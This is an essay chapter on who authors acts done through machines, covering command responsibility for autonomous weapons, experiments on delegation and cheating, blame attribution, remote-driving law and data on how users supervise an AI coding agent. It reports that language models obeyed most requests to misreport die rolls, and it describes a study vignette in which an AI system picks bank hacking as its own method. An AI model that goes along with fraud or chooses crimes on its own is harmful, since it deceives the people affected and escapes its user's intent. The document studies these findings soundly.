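Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, military commanders can be guilty of war crimes they neither committed nor ordered. Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's founding treaty makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. In 2005, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described command responsibility as responsibility for a failure to act, and stressed that commanders are not held responsible as though they had personally committed the crime.

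A commander who orders a massacre is one of its authors. One who hears about it the next day and does nothing is the author of that failure to act. Command responsibility, like Morrisons' liability for its employee, applies to someone who didn't commit the act. But it is much harsher because it can send the commander to prison, so it requires the commander to be personally at fault. Distance can weaken the case against a commander. When the court acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba on appeal in 2018, the judges thought the trial court had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops in another country from afar.

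The doctrine of command responsibility does not transfer easily to machines, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a loitering munition cannot commit one. If a munition hits an ambulance, prosecutors would have to show that someone launched it with a guilty mind, or that a human subordinate used it criminally and the commander let it happen. Himmelreich's argument that superiors can be responsible because they are in command may well be right morally, but criminal law does not yet have an equivalent for weapons.

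American policy holds people responsible. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not the software (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The June 2026 memorandum likewise keeps commanders at every level personally accountable, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). These statements prevent officers from blaming the machine, but do not give them more time or a better picture of the target.

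Part of command responsibility still applies to autonomous weapons, because it also covers what commanders do after they learn of a harmful strike. If a munition hits an ambulance, the commander cannot court-martial it as they could a soldier, but can stop using that model until someone finds out why it happened. A commander who reads the report of the strike and orders another launch over the same town has made a new decision, with knowledge that the officer who ordered the first launch may not have had.

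## Experiments on people who act through machines

Armed forces hold a commander responsible for a strike that a crew or a munition carries out, but this rule does not ensure that people behave as if the act were their own or feel that it is. Psychologists and economists have tested both the behaviour and the feeling in experiments. They have also asked onlookers whom they blame when a person and a machine cause harm together.

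### Cheating by rule, by example and by dial

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls. Each participant watched ten rolls on a screen and earned a cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

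In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A program that followed the participant's rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 1, report 1" | About 75% |
| A program trained on one of three sets of example reports, which the participant picked | About 50% |
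| A program with a goal, which the participant set on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to use the program. About half of them did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by most people's wish to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie. Turning a dial towards profit produces the same lies without the person having to state one. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not observe it directly. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions afterwards but could not clearly interpret the answers.

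Vagueness also cannot explain why people who wrote rules were less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves, a result that Köbis and colleagues had not expected. A false rule is as explicit as a false report, and it leaves no doubt that the person who wrote it chose the lie.

The 15% figure calls for some caution because someone who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accurate end counted as honest. Still, the main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The vaguer methods also increased full cheating relative to partial cheating, which is harder to explain as carelessness.

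The people who turned the dial seem to have authored the false reports, if the test is whether they would recognise false reporting as a way of doing what they asked. The die had already landed, so the program could only earn more by reporting numbers the die had not shown. A buyer who asks an AI agent for a cheap laptop is in a different position, because the agent has plenty of honest ways to find one.

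Most people instruct AI agents in ordinary language rather than with a dial, and experiments using written instructions had less alarming results. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for an AI model. Participants classed about a quarter of their own instructions as requests to cheat, while outside raters put the figure at 40%. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar study about tax, where the money went to the Red Cross, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income and a human to declare 85%. The dial therefore seems to have increased cheating more than delegating to a machine did.

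Köbis and colleagues found a larger difference when they gave the instructions to other participants and to AI models. Across the two tasks, the human recipients obeyed about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the models obeyed about 60% to 95%. In the dice task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98% of these requests. Those models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy was to add a flat prohibition on misreporting to the end of the user's message. General reminders about honesty had much less effect on most of the models.

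A human proxy who refuses to cheat prevents the person giving the instructions from committing fraud through them. That person loses this protection by replacing the proxy with an obedient machine, even if their instructions are no worse than before.

### When programming makes people more considerate

In 2019 Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published a seemingly opposite result. In their first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans played a simulated driving game in groups of four. Each time the car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to help the environment. Half of them decided at each of ten stops, and the others programmed the car in advance. Those who programmed the car left the air conditioning off significantly more often.

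The researchers ran further experiments, with 1,225 volunteers in all, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The effect persisted when participants could change their minds during the game, and it did not depend on whether the other players cooperated. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports the researchers' explanation that programming makes selfish short-term rewards less salient, so people think more about broader goals.

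The same team had already found a similar effect with money and bargaining. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four studies in which people made fairer decisions when a programmed representative dealt with the other side for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, an experiment by another team, reports a similar result but cautions that results in this field seem to depend on the situation.

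The results can be reconciled. Köbis's participants were nearly all honest when they reported for themselves, so delegation had little room to improve their conduct. Many of de Melo's participants gave in to temptation when deciding on the spot. Perhaps acting through a machine weakens whatever a person would feel at the moment of acting, such as discomfort about reporting a false six or the heat in a hot car. Delegation would then make conduct worse when discomfort would have held people back, and better when they would have given in to temptation. Neither experiment tested this idea, and de Melo's participants were not actually in a hot car.

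The form of the instruction may matter too. The programmers in de Melo's experiment had to decide whether the air conditioning would be on or off. They could not avoid that decision by setting a dial to "maximise comfort".

Letting a machine decide during the act can have a different effect from programming it beforehand. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023), 150 pairs of online participants remotely steered real robotic cars in a game where somebody had to give way. Automatic braking made people give way more often, but the habit of returning the favour could collapse when drivers were free to leave the coordination to the machine. A follow-up with 120 pairs, *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado, 2025), compared real robotic vehicles with virtual ones and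 found that realism encouraged people to reciprocate but AI assistance overrode this effect. Distance alone did not make these drivers selfish, since all of them were driving remotely.

### Measuring the feeling of control

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects the *sense of agency*. They can ask people to rate it, but people may give the answer that sounds right. Many researchers therefore also measure *intentional binding*, an illusion in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time than they are.

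*Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes the usual method of measuring intentional binding. Participants press a key that causes a tone, and say when each seemed to happen. In separate trials, they judge the timing of a keypress or a tone that occurs alone. When the press causes the tone, people perceive the press as later and the tone as earlier than when each occurs alone. In the original experiment, by Patrick Haggard and colleagues, the gap seemed to widen when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's finger move. Other researchers ask people to estimate the interval, and treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

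Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this method in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, had to steer around other planes with four levels of help:

- The participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
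- The system suggested the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it.
- The system chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The system did everything while the participant watched.

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between pressing the button and learning whether the plane had avoided the conflict. Their estimates grew longer with every step towards automation. They also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and those ratings fell at every step. In the fully automatic version there was no button press, so participants timed the interval from a green light and a sound. This makes the estimates from that version harder to compare with the others, but it doesn't affect comparisons among the first three versions, where everyone pressed the same button.

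The third version closely resembles a purchase in which an AI agent assembles an order and the buyer approves it. The participants had the final say over each manoeuvre but felt less involved than when they had chosen the heading. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 13 participants and nine trials at each level. The level of automation also made no significant difference when the result came after 0.75 seconds, the shortest of the three delays.

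### People who only give the order

*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) examines people who decide on an act and have somebody else carry it out. In the first experiment, 36 women in groups of three took turns as commander, subordinate and victim. The subordinate could press one key to give the victim a painful electric shock, or another to spare her. In one condition, the subordinate chose freely and earned five cents for each shock. In the other, the commander told her which key to press, and both earned the money.

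Subordinates estimated the interval between the keypress and a tone at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely, and at 487 when they obeyed orders. Commanders' estimates averaged 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. By this measure, ordering a shock felt no different from watching another person decide to give one. But when the women rated how responsible they had felt, the average for commanding was 81.5%, which was not significantly below the 89% for acting freely and was about twice the 41% for obeying.

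The commanders' result might have arisen because they spoke their orders and made no hand movement. In a second experiment, with 33 women, the commander instead pressed a key that displayed her order on the subordinate's screen. Her time estimates still did not show a stronger sense of agency when the subordinate had to obey than when the subordinate could ignore the order.

In another part of that experiment, a random process determined whether the order on the screen matched the key the commander had pressed. The commanders' ratings of their own responsibility fell from 90% to 64%. Someone who uses an unpredictable AI agent is in a similar but milder position, since they know what they asked for but not exactly what the agent will do.

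The evidence on whether commanders behaved worse is inconsistent. In the first experiment, the women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave when choosing for themselves, 31.6 against 29.2 out of 60. In the second, they ordered fewer than they gave, 31.3 against 36.3. Caspar and colleagues suggest that this was because victims in the second experiment could not tell who had made the decision. Both samples were small and entirely female, and every participant knew that she would also play the other roles. The subordinates were also human, and a commander may feel differently about giving orders to a machine, which cannot share the blame or refuse.

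### Does binding measure agency at all?

Many researchers now doubt that intentional binding has much to do with intention. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* cites evidence that a causal link is necessary and sufficient to produce the effect in adults. It also describes a study of children in which the size of the effect hardly depended on whether the child or a machine started the sequence. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the earlier comparisons with involuntary movements had methodological flaws, and that more recent experiments have found similar binding without any intended action. Where intention did increase binding, the increase was small. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* lists other possible influences on binding, including attention and how predictable the outcome is.

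If these critics are right, the flight experiment needs a different interpretation. Pressing the button caused the manoeuvre in each of the first three versions, so the actual causal link was constant. But participants may have perceived it as weaker when the system had chosen the heading. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, concludes that automation changes how people perceive the causes of events. Participants may also have paid more attention after working out a heading themselves. Neither possibility affects their own ratings, which also fell.

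The criticism is more damaging to Caspar's findings about commanders, because their ratings and time estimates disagree. Caspar and colleagues suspect that the high ratings reflect what commanders thought they should feel. But the tone sounded whichever key the subordinate pressed, so the commander's decision had no effect on the tone she was timing. She did control whether there was a shock, and the ratings may be the better guide to how she felt about that.

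### Whom onlookers blame

Other people assign blame, so blame could in principle correct for what the person at the controls does not feel. In a set of experiments, Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about an accident in which a shared-control car kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a backup driver who is supposed to correct mistakes, and each can be a human or a machine.

When only the backup driver made a mistake, participants blamed it far more than the main driver, whether the backup was a human or a machine. When both drivers failed to act, participants blamed the human more. This difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale combining blame and causal responsibility in the first study, which had 786 participants, and almost the same in the second. It fell to about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles about the crash, and to 2.6 points when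 a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles. The tendency to blame the human more is probably real, but the national sample is the best guide to the general public, and the difference it found is too small to matter much.

Machines also received less blame when a human was involved. In the first study, participants gave a machine that was the main driver 68 points when its backup was another machine, but 57 when its backup was a human. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb blame for a system they had limited control over. The Patriot crews could easily have ended up in that position.

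Other studies have found that people judge machines more harshly. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one in which participants blamed automation for a crash more than they blamed a human for an equally severe one. It also describes a study in which participants considered a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but risk a child's life. They held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. The pilot controlled the missile in both versions, so control cannot explain the difference. Participants seem to have held the pilot to expectations that they did not apply to machines.

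Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, come closer to testing the difference between scripting and configuring. In their story, an AI system makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Some participants read that the user had told it to hack the accounts, others that the user had only asked for money, and others that the AI system had chosen both the goal and the method. About 50 people read each version and rated blame from 0 to 100.

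| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI system chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI system chose both | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame drops sharply when the AI system chooses the method, but this does not isolate the effect of leaving the steps open, because the user wanted a crime in the first version but not in the second. A fairer test would compare two innocent users, only one of whom had specified every step. Oddly, the user got no less blame when the AI system had chosen the goal itself. Participants may have held the user partly responsible just for running the system.

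Unlike the courts so far, these onlookers treated the AI system's choice of method somewhat like an intervening act. But their view may not be very stable. When Carro and Lagnado described the same AI system as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that carried out the plan, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. Adding a careless developer to the story also reduced the user's share, but hardly changed judgements of the AI system.

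Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the fault people assign to an AI system when the law does not allow it to bear any. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as a chatbot leaking a manuscript or an AI system deleting a company's data. The participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. Just over a third assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again.

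One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The second time, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. This change benefited the company at the expense of the victim, who would receive less compensation.

In 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI system, they moved some of its share of the blame to the user or the victim instead of giving it all to the company. This figure includes people who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, which is how American courts usually divide the share of someone who cannot pay. Without them, the figure is 27%. Some of the remaining changes could have come from answering the same question twice, since no comparison group answered twice without the explanation. Real jurors would also have heard evidence and discussed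 the case. Still, the result suggests that jurors may disagree about whose instrument the software was, even if the law treats it as an instrument.

Evidence on tele-operated robots is thinner. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey about operations that harmed a patient. When the surgeon made the main decisions, as in a case with a tele-operated robot, respondents held the surgeon responsible in 48.9% of answers. When a robot malfunctioned while carrying out the surgeon's plan, they held the manufacturer responsible in 63.4%. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, the surgeon was again the most common answer, at 39.5%, followed by the manufacturer at 25.1% and the hospital at 21.3%. The cases differed both in what went wrong and in who decided, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of autonomy on blame.

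*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an experiment in which people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour had not directly contributed to the result.

### Why a weak feeling does not cancel authorship

The commander in Caspar's experiment chose sixty times in a row whether the victim would suffer, and was paid for it. Even if her time estimates show that she felt like a spectator, the shocks were still her doing. The feeling of control seems to depend partly on moving one's own body and seeing the effect, but a person can make a decision without doing either. A general who orders an attack, for example, is its author even if he stays away from the front.

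The feeling can also occur without control. In 2004 Daniel Wegner and colleagues had participants watch themselves in a mirror while someone hidden behind them reached forward, so that the hidden person's arms appeared where the participants' own would be. Participants who heard instructions for each movement beforehand reported more control over the arms than those who did not.

How much onlookers blame someone is not a reliable measure of authorship either, because splitting an AI system in two can nearly halve the blame its user receives. Blame also depends on both what someone did and what onlookers think that person should have done.

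A weaker feeling of authorship could still make people less careful, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Berberian's participants felt less control as automation increased, and Köbis's participants cheated more when they could leave the details to a program, but neither experiment measured both feelings of control and behavior. Caspar and colleagues measured both, and found no relation between how much a woman's sense of agency weakened when she acted as a commander and how many extra shocks she ordered.

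Designers can change how a choice is worded more easily than how people feel about it. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A shopping agent could, for example, ask whether it may claim discounts the buyer is not entitled to. Some buyers would say yes, just as about a quarter of the participants wrote dishonest rules for the die rolls, but every buyer who answered would have decided whether the agent may lie.

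Asking for approval at the end is a weaker safeguard if the person approving has stopped checking. Berberian's system suggested headings that would avoid the other plane, so participants lost nothing by accepting them. The researchers left it to later work to test whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

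## Remote driving and tele-operated robots

Many driverless car companies employ people to approve what a car proposes, much as Berberian's participants approved headings in the flight simulator. A few companies have people steer the cars from an office instead. Distance made little difference to who authored a purchase, but driving is a harder test because a street can change before the picture of it reaches the screen.

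### Steering a car and advising one

In *remote driving*, a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. In Las Vegas, remote drivers at the German company Vay bring rental cars to customers, who then drive the cars themselves. In *remote assistance*, a person responds to queries from the vehicle or suggests a path, and the vehicle's software determines whether and how to move. A video from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows a remote worker suggesting a route to a car. The car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that path.

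A remote driver passes almost every test of authorship that philosophers have proposed, because the driver chooses each movement as it happens and can correct it. A remote assistant, who advises the vehicle's software, is more like a passenger who tells a taxi driver that the left lane is clear. If the taxi then hits a cyclist, we mostly want to know why the driver didn't look. Software cannot be held responsible for failing to look, so if the assistant is only an adviser, some other person or company has to count as the driver.

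In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) likens the people who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, in a letter to the same senator, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while its own staff see a car only when the car sends a request for help.

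### Who counts as the driver

Germany has allowed remote driving on approved routes since December 2025, in a trial that ends in November 2030. The transport ministry set the rules in an ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025). The person driving remotely must be in Germany, may drive only one vehicle at a time, and may not exceed 80 km/h. They are legally the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or are required to. Someone who falls asleep at the controls is therefore still the driver, because they have a duty to steer, although on Frankfurt's account they are not guiding the vehicle. The vehicle must have equipment that checks whether the driver is paying attention, and it must stop itself if they do not respond to a warning.

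Some of a driver's other duties make little sense at a distance. Bird & Bird's *Germany* raises the question of how someone in a control centre is supposed to put out a warning triangle after a breakdown, or wait at the scene of an accident. These gaps show how many rules assume that the driver is in the car, but they don't cast doubt on who was driving. The operator of the system may have to pay for an accident as well as the remote driver. CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* explains that the operator counts as the vehicle's keeper, and is liable even without being at fault.

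Britain has no comparable scheme for remote driving. The Law Commission (2023), which recommends legal reforms to the government, found that existing law on the subject was uncertain. It proposed banning remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless a safety driver sits in the car or the company obtains a special exemption. According to SCL's *Law Commission says that robust regulation needed before technology is on UK*, remote drivers would be responsible for their driving like any other driver, but not for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection. The Commission also wanted to ban driving from overseas, which New Law Journal's *Driverless cars* (2023) attributes to a lack of enforcement powers. British police would find it harder to arrest a driver in another country, even though that driver could be just as much the author of a crash in Britain.

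Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car does not travel autonomously if a person controls its motion, or watches it with a view to intervening immediately. When a car drives itself, a company called the *authorised self-driving entity* is responsible for how it drives. The *user-in-charge*, a person in the car who could take over, is generally immune from prosecution for the driving until the car has signalled them to take over and given them time to do so. If a trip has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

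California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that someone who remotely performs even part of the driving in real time is a *remote driver*, not a *remote assistant*. Both need a driving licence, but it can be a foreign one. If a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, police can send its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The rules set no penalty for these notices, although a human driver could be fined for the same violation and eventually lose their licence.

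California's vehicle code also has an older definition of an autonomous car's *operator*. If nobody is in the driver's seat, the operator is whoever causes the technology to engage. This definition is very close to Calderonio's start button and has the same weakness. When a company's software sends out hundreds of cars each morning, the company may be the operator of all of them even though nobody there decided to start any particular car.

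### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies about their remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee the next day that some of Waymo's remote staff were in the Philippines.

Waymo wrote in its letter that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars, though some cars will be parked or charging, and Waymo declined to give the actual ratio. In 2023 its former rival Cruise reported about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

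These figures refute the suspicion that remote workers secretly drive Waymo's cars. The fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week. If 70 people working around the clock drove all those miles, one car each, they would have to average about 340 miles an hour.

It is much harder to tell how often the workers influence what a car does. Waymo said its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers. But all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Neither side is neutral, since Markey is a critic of the industry and the companies were defending themselves. The table combines the letters with figures that some companies later gave his office.

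| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give the truck information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 to the worker, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | 200 |
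| Tesla | Change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Tesla's staff seem to be driving, rather than assisting, when they take direct control. Waymo has a tool that comes close to this. A specially trained worker in the United States can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, to get it out of a fast lane. By February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo does not call this remote driving, but the worker would be deciding that the car should move, when, and in roughly what direction, so it would be hard to describe the worker as only an adviser if the car then hit something.

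A remote worker who only advises a car can still have a large influence on what it does. Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The worker resembles the analyst who mistakes a farmer for a fighter, but the analyst reports to a commander who decides whether to strike, and here software made the decision. Waymo, which hired the worker and designed the car to rely on the answers, is probably the best candidate for author. The incident shows that the safeguard can fail, but not how often, since investigators have no reason to look into bad advice that a car ignored.

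A shortage of staff can also matter more than anything an individual worker does. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly. Waymo explained that the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation first, and that a surge of requests delayed the answers. Each worker may have been able to help one car. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, but that doesn't ensure there are enough people to deal with every car.

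### Two kinds of delay

A car moving at 50 km/h travels 2.78 metres during a connection delay of 200 milliseconds, a little more than half its own length. The German ordinance calls this distance *Fahrtverzug*, which it defines as how far the car travels without the remote person's control because of delays in the connection.

Germany's normal limit of 200 milliseconds covers both the time the picture takes to reach the driver's screen and the time the command takes to return to the car. If the delay is longer, the driver must slow down enough to keep the distance the car travels during the delay the same. At 250 milliseconds, a driver doing 50 km/h must slow to 40. At half a second, the same formula gives 20 km/h. Doubling the one-way delay between Waymo's cars and its workers in the Philippines also gives a round trip of about half a second. Waymo says it avoids remote driving because driving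 is far more sensitive to delay than giving advice.

People also need time to understand what they see. If a remote worker needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a car at 50 km/h will have gone 139 metres, 50 times as far as it goes during the 200-millisecond delay. Ten seconds is a reasonable figure. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people short animated clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the final moment. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants only had to watch during the clips, so a worker who is also reading a message from the car might take longer.

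Someone who has been driving remotely since the start of the trip already knows the scene and loses only the 2.78 metres, so they still seem to be the author of the driving. If they instead take over a moving car without warning, they have the controls for ten seconds before they know the scene well enough to use them. Under German law they would be the driver from the first moment, but for those ten seconds they have little more influence over the car than a passenger does.

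Companies can avoid this problem by handing over control only when the car is stopped. Tesla's staff can start direct control only under this condition, so the time they take to understand the scene delays the trip without endangering anyone in the car's path. With remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself while the worker thinks, so the worker's answer may be out of date by the time it arrives.

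### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was sitting behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. When it identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake for another second because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms. Uber had also set the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

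Vasquez was looking down for much of the last few seconds before the crash. Police said her phone was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages. The NTSB called her failure to watch the road the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had stopped sending a second employee in each car.

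In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation.

Many people regard Vasquez as a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and argues that blaming the nearest human likewise protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, whether or not it actually closed. The valve had stuck open, and the operators who misread the light took much of the blame.

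But Vasquez had accepted a duty to watch, which was most of her job. She had a working brake, and police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. She therefore had much more control than the Patriot crews did. Someone who accepts a duty to watch and then neglects it can hardly blame the machine for the result.

But the duty to watch makes Vasquez the author of her failure to watch, not of everything the car did. She did not choose the one-second delay and may not have known about it. Uber's managers and engineers made those decisions, and could have been to blame for them without her being any less to blame for looking away. It seems unfair that only she faced criminal charges. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her share of the blame against Uber's.

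Britain's immunity for users-in-charge should prevent some such cases, but it would not have covered Vasquez, whose car still needed constant supervision.

Elish's account also suggests that blame would fall elsewhere when no human operator is nearby. That is roughly what happened to Cruise in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The state withdrew Cruise's driverless permits, partly over claims that the company had not shown officials the whole video, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that the absence of a safety driver changed who was blamed, but Cruise had no safety driver to blame.

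### Robots with people behind them

When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it said one of its employees could steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned. Owners could schedule these sessions and keep the robot out of certain rooms. In Tokyo, robots made by Telexistence restock drinks in convenience stores. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that workers in Manila each watch about 50 of these robots and take over when one has trouble, about 4% of the time.

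Suppose an owner tells a household robot to clear the table, and a remote worker steering it throws away an important letter. The owner, the worker and the maker are all candidates for author. The owner asked for a clear table, but would not recognise throwing away the letter as a way of clearing it. The worker threw the letter away, but perhaps didn't realise what it was because the camera showed only a crumpled envelope. The maker chose the camera and trained the worker, and as the employer it may have to pay, as Morrisons did. The worker, though probably unknown to the owner, is the best candidate for author of this act.

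If the software had thrown the letter away by itself, the worker would no longer be a candidate for author of the act, and the maker would be a much stronger one. The owner might see the same movement in both cases. A worker who reads the letter out of curiosity is easier to judge, because they freely chose to do so and nobody sent the robot to do it.

Hidden workers can lose credit as well as escape blame. At a Tesla event in October 2024, robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people assisted them remotely, and not every guest realised this. Elish and Tim Hwang had noticed a similar imbalance in the history of aviation, which they summed up in the title of a 2015 paper, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*

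A log of who was in control at each moment would settle many of these disputes. Germany requires the keepers of remotely driven cars to store this data and give it to people who need it for a claim after an accident. Someone whose household robot has thrown away a letter depends on what the maker chooses to record and share. Even a complete log of commands would only show that the worker closed the robot's hand around the envelope. To judge whether the worker should have known not to throw it away, the owner would also need the video the worker saw. A maker that promises not to keep recordings of people's homes may have deleted that video.

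## AI agents in use

Someone who wants to know what an AI agent did depends on the maker's records, as with a household robot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of its data on Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on its user's computer. The data show fairly precisely what users approve and how often they step in.

### Approving and interrupting

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default showed the user each action it was about to take and waited for approval, though users could turn these prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the program fewer than 50 times ran about 20% of their sessions without any manual approval, and the share was over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

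Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic counts a *turn* from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, which would make them rather like Frankfurt's coasting driver.

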